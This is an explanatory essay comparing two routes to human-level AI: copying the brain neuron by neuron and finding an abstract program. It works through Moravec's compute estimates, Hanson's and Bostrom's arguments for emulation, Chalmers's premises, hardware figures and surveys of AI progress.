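# Copying the brain neuron by neuron or finding an abstract program: which route to human-level AI is easier

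## The two routes and what "easier" can mean

There are two ways to get human-level intelligence out of a computer. One is to copy the brain by mapping its cells and the connections between them, then having a computer work out what each cell does from moment to moment. The other is to find a different program that can do what people's brains do, whether or not anything inside it resembles a cell. Copying requires little theory of thought but a lot of measurement and computing. The different program should need less computing, but a person or a training procedure has to find it first. In *Ripples and Puddles*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2000) described this trade-off and warned that both the search and the computing might prove harder than people hoped.

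### What there is to copy

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells. When enough excitation builds up in it, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre called the axon. Synapses are tiny junctions along the axon and at its ends, where the pulse usually releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and the strengths change with experience, which neuroscientists think is how brains learn and remember.

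The usual count for a human brain is 86 billion neurons, of which about 69 billion are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, and 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the 86 billion figure to a study of four male brains, which supports an average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A second study, of five elderly women, points to between 61 and 73 billion. The number of synapses is much less certain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give a tenfold range of 100 to 1,000 trillion, or very roughly 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. In human recordings, neurons often average between one spike every two seconds and four spikes a second, and some cortical neurons reach 10 to 20 or more a second during a task.

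To run a model of a neuron is to keep a few numbers for it and update them over and over. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest spiking models, has a single changing number, the voltage *u* across the cell's membrane. Input raises or lowers it, it leaks back towards a resting value, and when it crosses a threshold the program records a spike and resets it. For a time step Δt the update is

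*u*(new) = *u* + (Δt/τ) × (*u*(rest) − *u* + *J*)

where τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks away and *J* is the input arriving at that moment, scaled to a voltage. If the program works out Δt/τ beforehand, this takes one subtraction, two additions and a multiplication. Four operations per step means 4 per simulated millisecond with steps of a millisecond, and 40 with steps of a tenth of that. Zanichelli and colleagues report the same range from the literature.

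More faithful models take more computation. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the flow of sodium and potassium through the membrane, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per simulated millisecond. Like simpler models, it is a *point neuron* in its basic form, meaning that it treats the cell as a single point. A *multi-compartment neuron* divides the cell into several electrically distinct parts, each with its own voltage, and the computation grows with the number of parts. The program also has to model the synapses, which are so numerous that they often account for most of the computation. Building such a simulation doesn't require knowing what any given neuron is for.

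### Same causes or same outputs

A *neuron-level emulation* is a program that represents each neuron and its connections and reproduces the brain's own causal steps at that level of detail. A *whole brain emulation* does this, or something finer, for an entire brain (Zanichelli and colleagues require at least 90 percent of the neurons, since the literature uses "whole brain" loosely). An *abstract program* has human-like abilities, but its parts need not correspond to neurons. People can write it line by line, or a machine can learn it from data. The large language models behind today's chatbots belong in this second group. Engineers call them neural networks and speak of their "neurons", but these are terms in a formula, loosely inspired by biology, and none of them represents a biological cell.

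"Emulation" here has a narrower sense than in everyday speech, one that Zanichelli and colleagues take from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. In their usage, a simulation matches a system's outputs given the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever means. An emulation matches the outputs because it implements the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

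Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. Such a model can learn the writer's style and opinions and produce plausible new entries. But the diary contains far less information than the writer's brain, so many different brains would be consistent with the same diary. If the model is asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, its answer will most likely be made up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

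Whether a program emulates the brain or only simulates it depends on the chosen level of detail. A program that follows every spike but replaces the chemistry inside each cell with a formula emulates the network but only simulates the cells. A program can also meet the definition of an emulation and still be a poor copy. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a "minimal brain emulation" along seven dimensions, including wiring accuracy, range of cell types and time resolution. They treat faithfulness as a separate matter, which researchers have to measure against the living brain.

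An abstract program need not simulate any particular person. The diary model is meant to reproduce one writer, so it fails when it departs from her. A program that proves theorems and drafts contracts as well as people do has no such target and may work by steps that no brain takes. The diary example is therefore a good argument against reconstructing a person from her outputs, but it does not show that a program must copy a brain's causes to be as capable as a brain. As with the diary model, a program that has only learned the patterns in its training data may still fail in situations unlike any it was trained on. We have to test the program to find out how badly it fails, because the definition of emulation does not settle that question.

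### The size of computers

Speed and memory give a rough idea of what a computer can do. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition. FLOP without the "/s" is a total, as in *training compute*, the number of operations that go into training a model. Memory is measured in bytes and limits how much the machine can keep ready to work on.

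A fast computer can still have too little memory to run a brain model, which must keep the current state of every neuron and synapse quickly accessible. Memory has also grown far more slowly than speed. According to figures from Zanichelli and colleagues, the American supercomputer El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004, but has only 540 times the memory.

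Moravec's essay implies that a personal computer of 2000 performed about 100 million calculations per second, since he equated his estimate for the brain, 100 trillion calculations per second, with about a million PCs of the day. This figure may be off by a factor of ten, because his "calculations" are not quite FLOP and elsewhere in the essay he describes computers as approaching billions of steps per second.

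A modern graphics processor, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple operations at once, and such chips now do much of the computing in AI. NVIDIA, the largest maker of them, lists its 2026 Rubin GPU at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, which equals about 40 million of Moravec's PCs. The listed speed is 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers, which carry more digits, and 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for very coarse 4-bit numbers, which can be good enough for running a trained AI model. The chip's listed speed therefore varies by a factor of nearly 400 with the precision, so any comparison between a brain and a computer depends on which precision is used.

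Data centres run tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips together. NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt site lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which together provide 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16 bits and 12 petabytes of GPU memory, or about 300 gigabytes per chip. The largest existing sites draw about ten times that power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average.

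A different site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the most computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* earlier projected that it would have the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s. The H100 is an older NVIDIA chip that does roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits, so the total comes to about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. That figure is a projected peak speed, and real programs often run well below the peak. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

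### Three kinds of cost

"Easier" can mean needing fewer resources of three kinds, and a route that needs less of one kind may need more of another. *Running resources* are the computing power and memory needed to operate a finished system at human speed. *Search resources* are the human thought, experiments and training computation needed to find a program that works. *Measurement resources* are the money, time and instruments needed to obtain the data that specify a brain, above all its *connectome*, the map of which neurons connect to which and through which synapses.

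The burden of measurement falls almost entirely on the copying route. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, in one large electron-microscope dataset from a mouse, a person needs about 40 hours, or around $400 of labour, to check and correct the nearby branches of a single axon after software has made the first tracing. Newer tools could greatly reduce that. An abstract program that learns also needs data, but much of it can be text and pictures that people have already produced in bulk.

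Both routes require a search, though copying the brain requires a narrower one than looking for a theory of thought. Even with a perfect wiring diagram, researchers would have to choose neuron models and adjust their parameters until the whole behaved like the living tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues give no general estimate of what this fitting would require, because it varies too much from case to case. Their hardware estimates cover only running the model.

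The costs also fall at different times. Developers pay for search and measurement mostly once, but they pay to run the system for every copy and every hour. A program that took decades to find but runs on a laptop is cheap from then on, whereas a brain copy that fills a data centre stays expensive until hardware improves. Developers can also get quotes for microscopes and GPUs, but not for a missing idea. Past progress is a poor guide to which route costs less, because the effort put into each has been so uneven. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

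A pocket calculator illustrates the separation. Suppose an engineer has one with an undocumented chip and wants a program that does the same job. She could copy the chip by grinding it down layer by layer, photographing each layer, tracing every transistor and wire, and writing a program that computes the state of each transistor at every tick of the clock. This might take her weeks at the microscope, but she wouldn't need to know how the chip multiplies. The copy would be very slow. If the chip has 5,000 transistors and takes 200 ticks to add two numbers, the program makes a million updates per addition. Or she could write a new calculator program in an afternoon without measuring the chip at all, and it would need perhaps one machine instruction per addition.

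Writing a new one is much easier here, but only because people worked out arithmetic long ago. If the calculator were replaced by a chip that does something nobody knows how to program, writing a new version would take open-ended research instead of an afternoon. Copying the chip would still take the same work with a microscope and the same tracing of wires. Much of the disagreement over the two routes is about how far the brain resembles this second chip.

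Copying can also fail, because one mistraced wire can ruin the output, and an engineer who does not understand the chip will have trouble finding the mistake. Even a successful copy has the original's quirks. If the chip rounds the last digit oddly, so does the copy. The new calculator rounds correctly, a difference few users mind.

### Human-level work and particular people

"Human-level" here means performance across the range of human intellectual work, which doesn't require reproducing an individual's quirks. Copying a particular person is a stricter goal, because quirks are a large part of what the copy has to preserve. People disagree about how strict it is. Zanichelli and colleagues review some arguments that a faithful copy would need a simulation of the person's original body, because her learned movements fit the dimensions of her own limbs and her temperament depends on her own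 hormones. The counterargument is that people remain who they are after losing limbs or getting cochlear implants, so a workable generic body should be enough.

Very little of this matters for intellectual work. A copy that had lost its donor's childhood memories but kept her grasp of chemistry would fail as a copy of her but might still do her job. The work standard does require a copy to be able to learn, because people learn as they work. The simplified brain models behind Zanichelli and colleagues' hardware estimates leave out lasting changes in synapses, so they could not form new memories. An emulation with the same omission would fall short of human level, however closely it matched the brain when it was scanned.

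## Moravec's argument: finer detail simplifies the search and raises the computing cost

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 100 trillion calculations per second without simulating any neurons. He took a piece of nervous tissue whose function engineers could already reproduce in software, counted the instructions the software needed, and scaled that count up to the whole brain. The rest of his argument is about what happens when a programmer works with smaller or larger pieces.

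### From the retina to the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He wrote that it has about 100 million neurons, which feed about a million output fibres. Each fibre signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina as a whole does this about ten times a second.

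Robot vision programs also detect edges and movement, by comparing the brightness of neighbouring points or of successive images. Moravec put the cost at about 100 computer instructions per detection, which gives

100 instructions × 1,000,000 patches × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions per second

Moravec estimated that the brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he put the total for the brain at 100 trillion instructions per second. Dividing by 100 billion neurons, a common round number at the time, he got 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He thought this was probably too few to simulate a neuron. Even the leaky integrate-and-fire model needs 4,000 operations per second with millisecond steps, not counting synapses. His estimate was for efficient programs that do the combined job of a large group of neurons.

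Scaling from the retina to the whole brain is the weak step in Moravec's estimate. A billion instructions shared among the retina's 100 million neurons is 10 per neuron, but his total for the brain works out to 1,000 per neuron. The figures differ because he scaled by volume, and the brain has 100,000 times the retina's volume but only about 1,000 times its neurons. In comments published with the paper, Anders Sandberg argued for scaling by neuron count. (He concluded that Moravec's total was ten to a hundred times too small, but by his method it is too large by that factor.) Moravec replied that volume was the better guide, because evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, and should favour whichever arrangement computes more in a given space. He granted that the retina might do more or less computation for its volume than the average piece of brain.

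He also used chess to check his estimate. The computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of about 3 trillion instructions per second when playing chess, or a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. But Moravec had no independent reason for choosing that fraction, so the agreement is weak evidence for his estimate.

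Later opinion on using the retina to estimate the brain's computing needs is mixed. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gave these estimates less weight than ones built up from neurons and synapses. He was unsure how much computing it takes to reproduce everything the retina does, and how closely the retina resembles the rest of the brain. The retina researcher Markus Meister was more favorable in an interview, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019). He said that compact models account for something like 80 percent of the variation in the retina's responses to natural scenes, that the retina's circuits are not especially simple, and that he would be sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to get an upper limit on the computing needed to simulate the brain.

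Moravec (2000) himself called the step "a risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. The risk to a forecast is smaller than it sounds, because if computers double in power every year, a hundredfold error moves the date by less than seven years.

### Three sizes of piece

In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec used *grain* to mean the size of the piece of brain that each unit of a program represents. His estimate of 100 trillion calculations per second assumes a middle grain, at which a few hundred thousand calculations per second do the job of a few hundred neurons. The programmer has to know what such a group of neurons does, such as finding edges, but can get the same result another way.

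When a program represents each neuron separately, the programmer can't replace the brain's methods with more efficient ones. If a hundred neurons detect an edge in a roundabout way, the program has to do it the same way. But nobody has to invent an edge-detection algorithm. Moravec wrote that, given good models of neurons and a wiring diagram, building the program would be a straightforward network simulation, and the remaining AI problem would be one of instruments and computing power.

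At the coarse level of detail, the units are whole mental functions, such as recognising a face or planning a route, and their inner workings need not resemble the brain's. Moravec accepted that such programs might run on the computers of 2000, as traditional AI researchers hoped, but might take geniuses lifetimes to devise. He added that even the most efficient might need far more computing power than a PC has.

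### Why a coarser grain cannot cost more

The part of this about computing cost is close to a theorem. Consider all the programs that pass some fixed test of human-level performance. Let *S*(coarse) be those that do the job of each mental function, by whatever means. Let *S*(middle) be those that also have a part doing the job of each small group of neurons, and *S*(fine) those that also have a part for every neuron. If the pieces fit inside one another, so that each group consists of whole neurons and each function of whole groups, then

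*S*(fine) ⊆ *S*(middle) ⊆ *S*(coarse)

where ⊆ means "is contained in". Now let *C* stand for the running cost of the cheapest program in a set. The cheapest program in *S*(fine) also belongs to *S*(middle), so the cheapest program in *S*(middle) costs the same or less. The same reasoning applies one level up:

*C*(coarse) ≤ *C*(middle) ≤ *C*(fine)

This applies only to the programs that need the least computing power possible at each level of detail. A poorly designed coarse-grained program can easily need more computing power than a good neuron simulation.

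The inequality also doesn't give the size of the saving, which could be zero. Moravec's figures lead to very different estimates. Simulating the retina's 100 million neurons with the simplest spiking model would take 400 billion operations per second, against 1 billion for the edge-detecting program, so moving to the middle grain saves a factor of 400. For the whole brain, where he allowed 1,000 instructions per neuron instead of 10, the same comparison gives a factor of only 4. Both ratios are rough, because they leave out the computation needed for synapses and because many retinal cells don't fire spikes at all. Even a rough ratio isn't available for the step from groups of neurons to whole functions, because in 2000 nobody had a program for a whole human mental function whose instructions Moravec could count.

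### Is a larger space harder to search?

The inequality also doesn't show how hard any of these programs is to find. Moravec claimed that finer detail simplifies the search by shrinking the space of possible programs. Whether it does depends on what the searcher is looking for, and Moravec didn't distinguish between possible goals.

If she wants the cheapest program of all, a larger space usually means more work, because she has more rivals to rule out. (There are exceptions. Finding the best solution to a scheduling problem in whole numbers is often harder than finding the best solution when fractions are allowed, although the whole-number solutions are a subset.)

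If she only wants a working program that she can afford to run, the size of the space matters less than the share of programs in it that work. If she tests programs in random order and one in a small space of a thousand works, she'll need about 500 tests on average. In a space of a million programs, she'll need about 100 if 10,000 work, but about 90,000 if only ten do. She can also search just the small space within the larger one, so the extra programs never have to make her search harder.

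Working neuron by neuron is still easier in one respect, because a working brain exists to copy and its parts correspond one to one with the parts of the program. This advantage has little to do with the size of the search space, since trying out wiring diagrams for 86 billion neurons at random would never finish. Someone copying a brain can look up each connection in the specimen instead. Moravec called this a simpler search, but it mostly replaces search with measurement, so it saves work only to the extent that the connections can be measured.

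How common adequate programs are in the larger space is an empirical question. Artificial neural networks offer one hint that they may be common. Their units add up weighted inputs and pass the sum through a simple curved or bent function, and Carlsmith notes that engineers can, to some extent, swap one such function for another. Moravec gave another reason for optimism when he replied to the economist Robin Hanson in the comments on the 1998 paper. He estimated that evolution had produced natural intelligence in at most about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, including failures, and assumed that engineers could do it with a feasible amount of trial and error. A brain didn't have to be as efficient as possible to evolve, as long as it was good enough for its owner to survive.

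### The compiler that would have to solve AI

Moravec mentioned in passing a way to get both an easy search and a program that needs little computing power. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. An *optimising* compiler also rearranges the code to run faster without changing the results, for example by computing a repeated quantity once and storing it. Moravec imagined one powerful enough to turn a neuron-level simulation of a brain into efficient code that has the same inputs and outputs but looks like a traditional AI program.

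Ordinary compilers make small, local changes by known rules, but no such rule would turn a hundred simulated neurons into a few lines of edge detection. A compiler that could do this would have to recognize that the neurons are finding edges, then produce a method that needs less computation. For the parts of the brain that do planning or conversation, it would also have to find efficient programs, which is the problem AI researchers were trying to solve. Moravec concluded that such a compiler would need superhuman mental power, though perhaps of a narrow and relatively simple kind.

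Unlike those researchers, the compiler would have a working simulation. It could feed in any input, record the output and check a proposed replacement piece by piece. Checking samples wouldn't prove that two programs agree on every input, but it would quickly expose many bad replacements. Researchers have since done something like this on a tiny scale by training networks to imitate single neurons. If the method could work for a whole brain, a finished emulation, though expensive to run, would be a source of more efficient programs.

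### The bet on perception

Moravec expected a combination of these approaches to succeed first. He thought the middle grain, meaning programs for perception and movement that grow more capable in stages, would contribute most.

Moravec doubted that reasoning programs could be extended downwards into the rest of the mind. People can't observe their own unconscious processes well enough to write them down, and those processes involve billions of neural signals, while only a few bits of a problem pass through conscious thought. He thought that copying neurons might lead to simulations of entire animal nervous systems within decades, but that progress would be too slow for this route to reach human-level AI first. He cited the computing power needed to simulate such fine detail, ethical obstacles as the simulations approached human scale, and a rule from Valentino Braitenberg, who analysed small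 nervous systems and designed artificial ones.

Braitenberg called his rule "uphill analysis and downhill synthesis", and his book *Vehicles* illustrates it with imaginary machines. According to the statistician Cosma Shalizi, the book starts with very simple machines and adds complications until it becomes hard not to describe them as having minds. One simple machine is a cart with two light sensors at the front, each wired to drive the wheel on the opposite side. A lamp on the left excites the left sensor, which speeds up the right wheel and turns the cart towards the lamp. This cart is easy to design, but someone who could only watch it move would find it much harder to work out what was inside.

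The rule is a good reason to expect slow progress in understanding brains, but a weaker one to expect slow progress in copying them, because someone working from a wiring diagram doesn't have to guess the structure from the behaviour or explain how the structure produces it. Moravec's narrower point was that people who don't understand a simulation have little idea how to modify it, which would slow its applications. That seems right, but it concerns what people could do with an emulation once they had one. The rule is also a reason to prefer synthesis only where somebody knows how to design the circuit. A cart that chases lamps needs only two wires, but nobody in 2000 had a design for a mind.

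Moravec answered that evolution had already shown a route made of small steps. He estimated that the largest nervous systems had doubled in mass about every 15 million years since the first ones appeared, and that human gadgets were growing more complex about 10 million times as fast. A commercial robot industry would select among designs, since each generation of robots would have to pay for itself, and engineers would use trial and error where they lacked insight. He expected to start with guidance systems for industrial vehicles and robot vacuum cleaners, then move to general-purpose "universal" robots. These would develop through four generations. The first would follow fixed programs, the second would learn from reward and punishment, the third would rehearse tasks in an internal model of the world, and the fourth would reason about that model. Reasoning programs would be added last,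 on top of perception.

*Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) revised the figures Moravec had published less than three years earlier in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. His original figure of 100 trillion instructions per second equals 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second).

| Generation of universal robot | Comparable animal | MIPS, 2000 estimate | MIPS, 2003 estimate | Arrival, as of 2003 |
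|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 5,000 | 10,000 | Perhaps by 2020 |
| Second | Mouse | 100,000 | 300,000 | Within about 30 years |
| Third | Monkey | 5 million | 10 million | Within about 40 years |
| Fourth | Human | 100 million | 300 million | Possibly within 50 years |

In 2000 he had expected the first generation perhaps by 2010, so the date slipped ten years in three.

### The thirty-year forecast

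In *Ripples and Puddles* Moravec wrote that computers with humanlike power were thirty years away. Closing the millionfold gap between a PC of 2000 and his estimate for the brain takes about 20 doublings. At the yearly doubling he reported for PCs since the mid-1990s, the gap would close in 2020. At the 18-month doubling he reported for the 1980s, it would take thirty years, so he either allowed ten extra years or assumed a slowdown. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he wrote that high-end PCs were just reaching 1,000 MIPS, ten times the speed implied by his million-PC comparison, which would reduce the gap to about 17 doublings.

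The hardware Moravec forecast arrived roughly on time. Carlsmith reported in 2020 that a single NVIDIA V100 chip did about 100 trillion FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. That price is ten times the $1,000 at which Moravec thought a humanlike machine would make economic sense, and a FLOP isn't quite the same as one of his instructions, but the match is close for a forecast spanning a factor of a million.

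A chip of that speed did not turn a robot into a competent servant. Commenters on the 1998 paper had warned about this. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided the fields in which progress had tracked computing power, such as chess and speech recognition, because those fields seemed limited by computing. Progress in other fields might depend on how much knowledge a program had. The computer scientist Włodzisław Duch called speed "just one necessary condition". Moravec held that computing power set the pace of progress under the conditions of the time, but he granted that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly had vastly more of it.

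Moravec's forecast also counted only the computing needed to run a mind, not to train one. The image-recognition network in Carlsmith's example needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. Moravec partly anticipated this in 1998, when he expected factories to train robot programs on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, then copy the results into every robot.

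The most advanced AI systems are learned neural networks. This fits Moravec's view, since he expected learning to displace hand-written rules as computers grew more powerful, and doubted that either hand-coded reasoning or neuron simulation would reach human-level AI first. But he didn't expect neural networks to be the method. In his 1998 replies he wrote that more specialised designs seemed "much superior for robots", because fast serial processors had freed engineers from the constraints of slow neurons. Today's language models don't belong to the middle grain either, since nobody builds them from parts that each do the job of a particular group of brain cells.

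Moravec expected robots to master physical chores first and abstract reasoning last, but the reverse happened. *Inside the AI Index* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that leading models now match or exceed people on doctoral-level science questions, while robots succeed at only 12 percent of household tasks such as folding clothes or washing dishes. The 12 percent figure is a benchmark result. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* reports that the top team achieved 12.4 percent full-task success on a test built around 1,000 realistic household activities, whereas the best method on a more controlled simulated benchmark averaged 89.4 percent. Epoch AI finds that the large majority of robots deployed in industry still follow scripted routines or have a person steering them remotely.

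The reversal probably happened because people had already written an enormous amount of text that a network could learn from, while nobody had kept a comparable record of how hands move when they fold a shirt. Moravec had counted on a large robot industry to produce that kind of experience, but the text was available before such an industry existed.

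## The case for copying neurons without understanding thought

Robin Hanson, the economist who had commented on Moravec's 1998 paper, disagreed with Moravec and thought that copying the brain neuron by neuron would probably produce human-level AI first. Hanson argued that copying a brain takes much less knowledge than designing a mind, and that ordinary AI research, which he had left in 1993 after eight years, was moving too slowly to get there sooner. His argument about knowledge is still persuasive, but his forecast about AI research has not held up.

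### Running old software on a new computer

Suppose someone wants to move a program from an old computer to a new one. She can watch the old program, guess how it works and write a new program that behaves the same way. Or she can write an emulator, which makes the new computer act like the old one, and run the old program on it unchanged. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson told the science journalist John Horgan that someone writing an emulator doesn't need to know how the old software works.

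A programmer writing an emulator needs to know how the old processor works. The MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple II home computer, has 56 instructions, such as adding a number to a running total or jumping to another point in the program. The emulator needs code for each of them, plus a model of the machine's memory and screen. It can then run games the programmer has never seen.

For a brain, the emulator is a set of cell models, and the old program is a scan of one person's brain. In *The Age of Em*, a talk about his book of the same name, Hanson listed three requirements. Computers have to be cheap, fast and highly parallel. Scans need fine enough spatial and chemical detail to show where each cell is, what type it is and what it connects to. And each type of cell needs a model of how it takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. He considered none of these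 good enough yet, but expected all three within roughly a century. The timing would depend on how fine a level of brain structure the models had to include.

Horgan asked why engineers should be able to emulate something that scientists can't explain. Hanson replied that explanation comes in degrees. People understand muscle, bone and blood in part, and engineers have built working replacements for some of the organs that exchange signals with the brain. An emulation would replace the brain's signal processing, and he thought that knowing how each type of cell handles signals would be enough to do that.

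The existing replacements benefit from a brain that can adapt to them. A person with a cochlear implant learns over months to make sense of its crude signal, which makes up for much of what the device gets wrong. A fully emulated brain would lack this advantage, because there would be no healthy brain left to adapt to it.

The comparison with old software also makes the job look easier than it is. The maker of the 6502 published a manual on what each instruction does, and a programmer can copy an old game without error. Neurons have no manual, so researchers would have to measure what each one does, and they would have to copy the brain from a scan that contains mistakes.

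### Knowing the parts and their interactions

Sandberg and Bostrom put the same idea more formally in their 2008 roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. They held that an emulation needs a database of the brain's low-level details and a set of local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. Researchers have to know how a piece of cortex is arranged and how it responds to signals, but not why it is arranged that way or what it contributes to thought.

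In a traffic simulation, the programmer gives each car a rule for keeping its distance from the car in front, and jams form although no line of the program mentions them. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap for brain emulation assumes that thinking would appear in a simulated brain in the same way. They list the assumptions behind this idea, including that people can understand the brain's components well enough to model them and that the model can leave out detail below some level.

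In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) had earlier argued for a "bottom-up" route that is easy to confuse with this one but does not involve copying an individual brain. Neuroscientists would find the brain's learning rules, of which he thought there might be only two or three, and the structure it has at birth. A network with those rules and that structure would then learn much as a child does, using cameras, microphones and touch sensors.

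Bostrom's main evidence was that the cortex is adaptable. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex when they read Braille by touch. If one region can take on another's function, the genes probably don't specify a separate intricate circuit for each mental skill, and researchers would have less to find out. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough for this approach by about 2012.

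Bostrom's route would have produced an abstract program, because he did not require a biologically realistic model. It needs far less measurement than straightforward copying, but it needs some theory of learning, which copying avoids. He mentioned mapping and emulating one particular brain only in a 2005 postscript, as an extreme version of the bottom-up method.

Neuroscience had not supplied the rules by 2012, but learning from large amounts of data turned out to work very well. Backpropagation made it work by tracing a network's errors backwards from the output to adjust its connections. Bostrom had thought this method unsuitable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons, but developers now use it to train networks with many billions of adjustable connections.

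### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the case for emulation as a short argument:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

Therefore, unless something gets in the way, there will be AI before long.

He used "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. Possible obstacles include a catastrophe or a decision not to build AI. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

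Premise 1 would fail if thought depended on something that no computer can calculate. Some physicists and philosophers have looked for such a thing in quantum effects inside neurons. Bostrom considered it implausible that these effects matter for high-level thought, and most of the dispute over emulation is about other questions.

Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, because a system that reproduces a person's patterns of behaviour will solve problems about as well as that person does. Chalmers didn't require the system to be conscious. But his definition of emulation makes premise 2 harder to satisfy. If researchers simulated every neuron and the resulting network had seizures or could not learn, they would not yet have emulated a brain in his sense.

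So premise 2 needs the most support. Chalmers pointed to people's steadily growing ability to understand and simulate biological systems, and to the possibility of simulating the underlying physics if other methods failed. This is a good reason to think that emulation is possible, but a much weaker reason to think that it is the easier route. The premises could all be true even if the first emulation took three hundred years to build and needed a country's entire electricity supply, or if an abstract program arrived first.

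### Why supporters call the route predictable

Supporters can point to a working example, the human brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts. They can also list in advance the steps needed to copy it, so critics can examine each step separately. Nobody can list the steps for finding an abstract program. Armstrong and Sotala, who sorted predictions about AI by type, classed the roadmap for copying the brain as a "plan", a claim that carrying out certain steps will achieve a certain goal.

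The predictions in Bostrom's 1998 paper have a mixed record. He extrapolated the speed of supercomputers and expected one to reach Moravec's 100 trillion operations per second between 2004 and 2008. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 260 trillion by October 2005. His guess about neuroscience in the same paper was wrong.

Hanson's three requirements divide in a similar way. People can track computing by its price per operation and scanning by its price per volume of tissue. Cell models are harder to track because researchers can measure how closely a model matches a living neuron, but nobody knows how close the match must be to copy a whole brain. Researchers have begun to test this on the small nervous systems of worms and flies.

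### A poll about the previous twenty years

Hanson's reason for expecting conventional AI to be slower was an informal poll. At a 2012 conference on uncertainty in AI, he asked a few people with twenty years in the field how far it had come in that time, as a share of the distance to human-level abilities. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he reported that they roughly agreed with his own answer of 5 to 10 percent, with no noticeable acceleration. If every twenty years cover the same share of the distance, the whole journey takes

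20 years ÷ 0.10 = 200 years, or 20 years ÷ 0.05 = 400 years

This is where the "2 to 4 centuries" in his talk came from, against roughly one century for emulation.

He kept collecting answers until 2017. He asked about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could redefine it to fit what had since succeeded. Melanie Mitchell said that analogical reasoning had come 5 percent of the way. Claire Cardie gave 20 percent for language processing, and Aaron Dollar gave less than 1 percent for robotic grasping. Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction problems, such as drawing up a timetable, had passed human ability two decades before.

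It was a reasonable idea to ask experts what they had seen instead of what they expected. But the sample was tiny, and Open Philanthropy described it as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress". AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, put almost the same question to a larger group of machine-learning researchers in 2016. In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, AI Impacts extrapolated both sets of answers in Hanson's way:

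| Respondents | Number | Median years from 2020 to human level in their subfield |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's poll | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

Hanson pointed out that everyone in his own poll had at least twenty years' experience. That explains part of the gap, though only eight people in the larger survey had that much experience. It also suggests that progress had sped up, since newcomers had seen only the recent years. In the 2016 survey, 67 percent of respondents said that progress in their subfield was accelerating. AI Impacts could count the views of nine people in Hanson's poll on this question, and four of them said the same.

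Assuming a constant rate of progress distorts the estimate most. Suppose a field's ability doubles every five years, rising from 1 unit to 16 in twenty years. If that gain of 15 units is 5 percent of the distance to human level, human level is at 301. Hanson's method gives another 380 years, but at the same doubling rate the field gets there in about 21. The researchers in Hanson's first round reported no acceleration, which is evidence against this kind of growth. However, some of the disagreement may be about what "acceleration" means. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* raises the question of whether respondents count steady exponential growth as acceleration.

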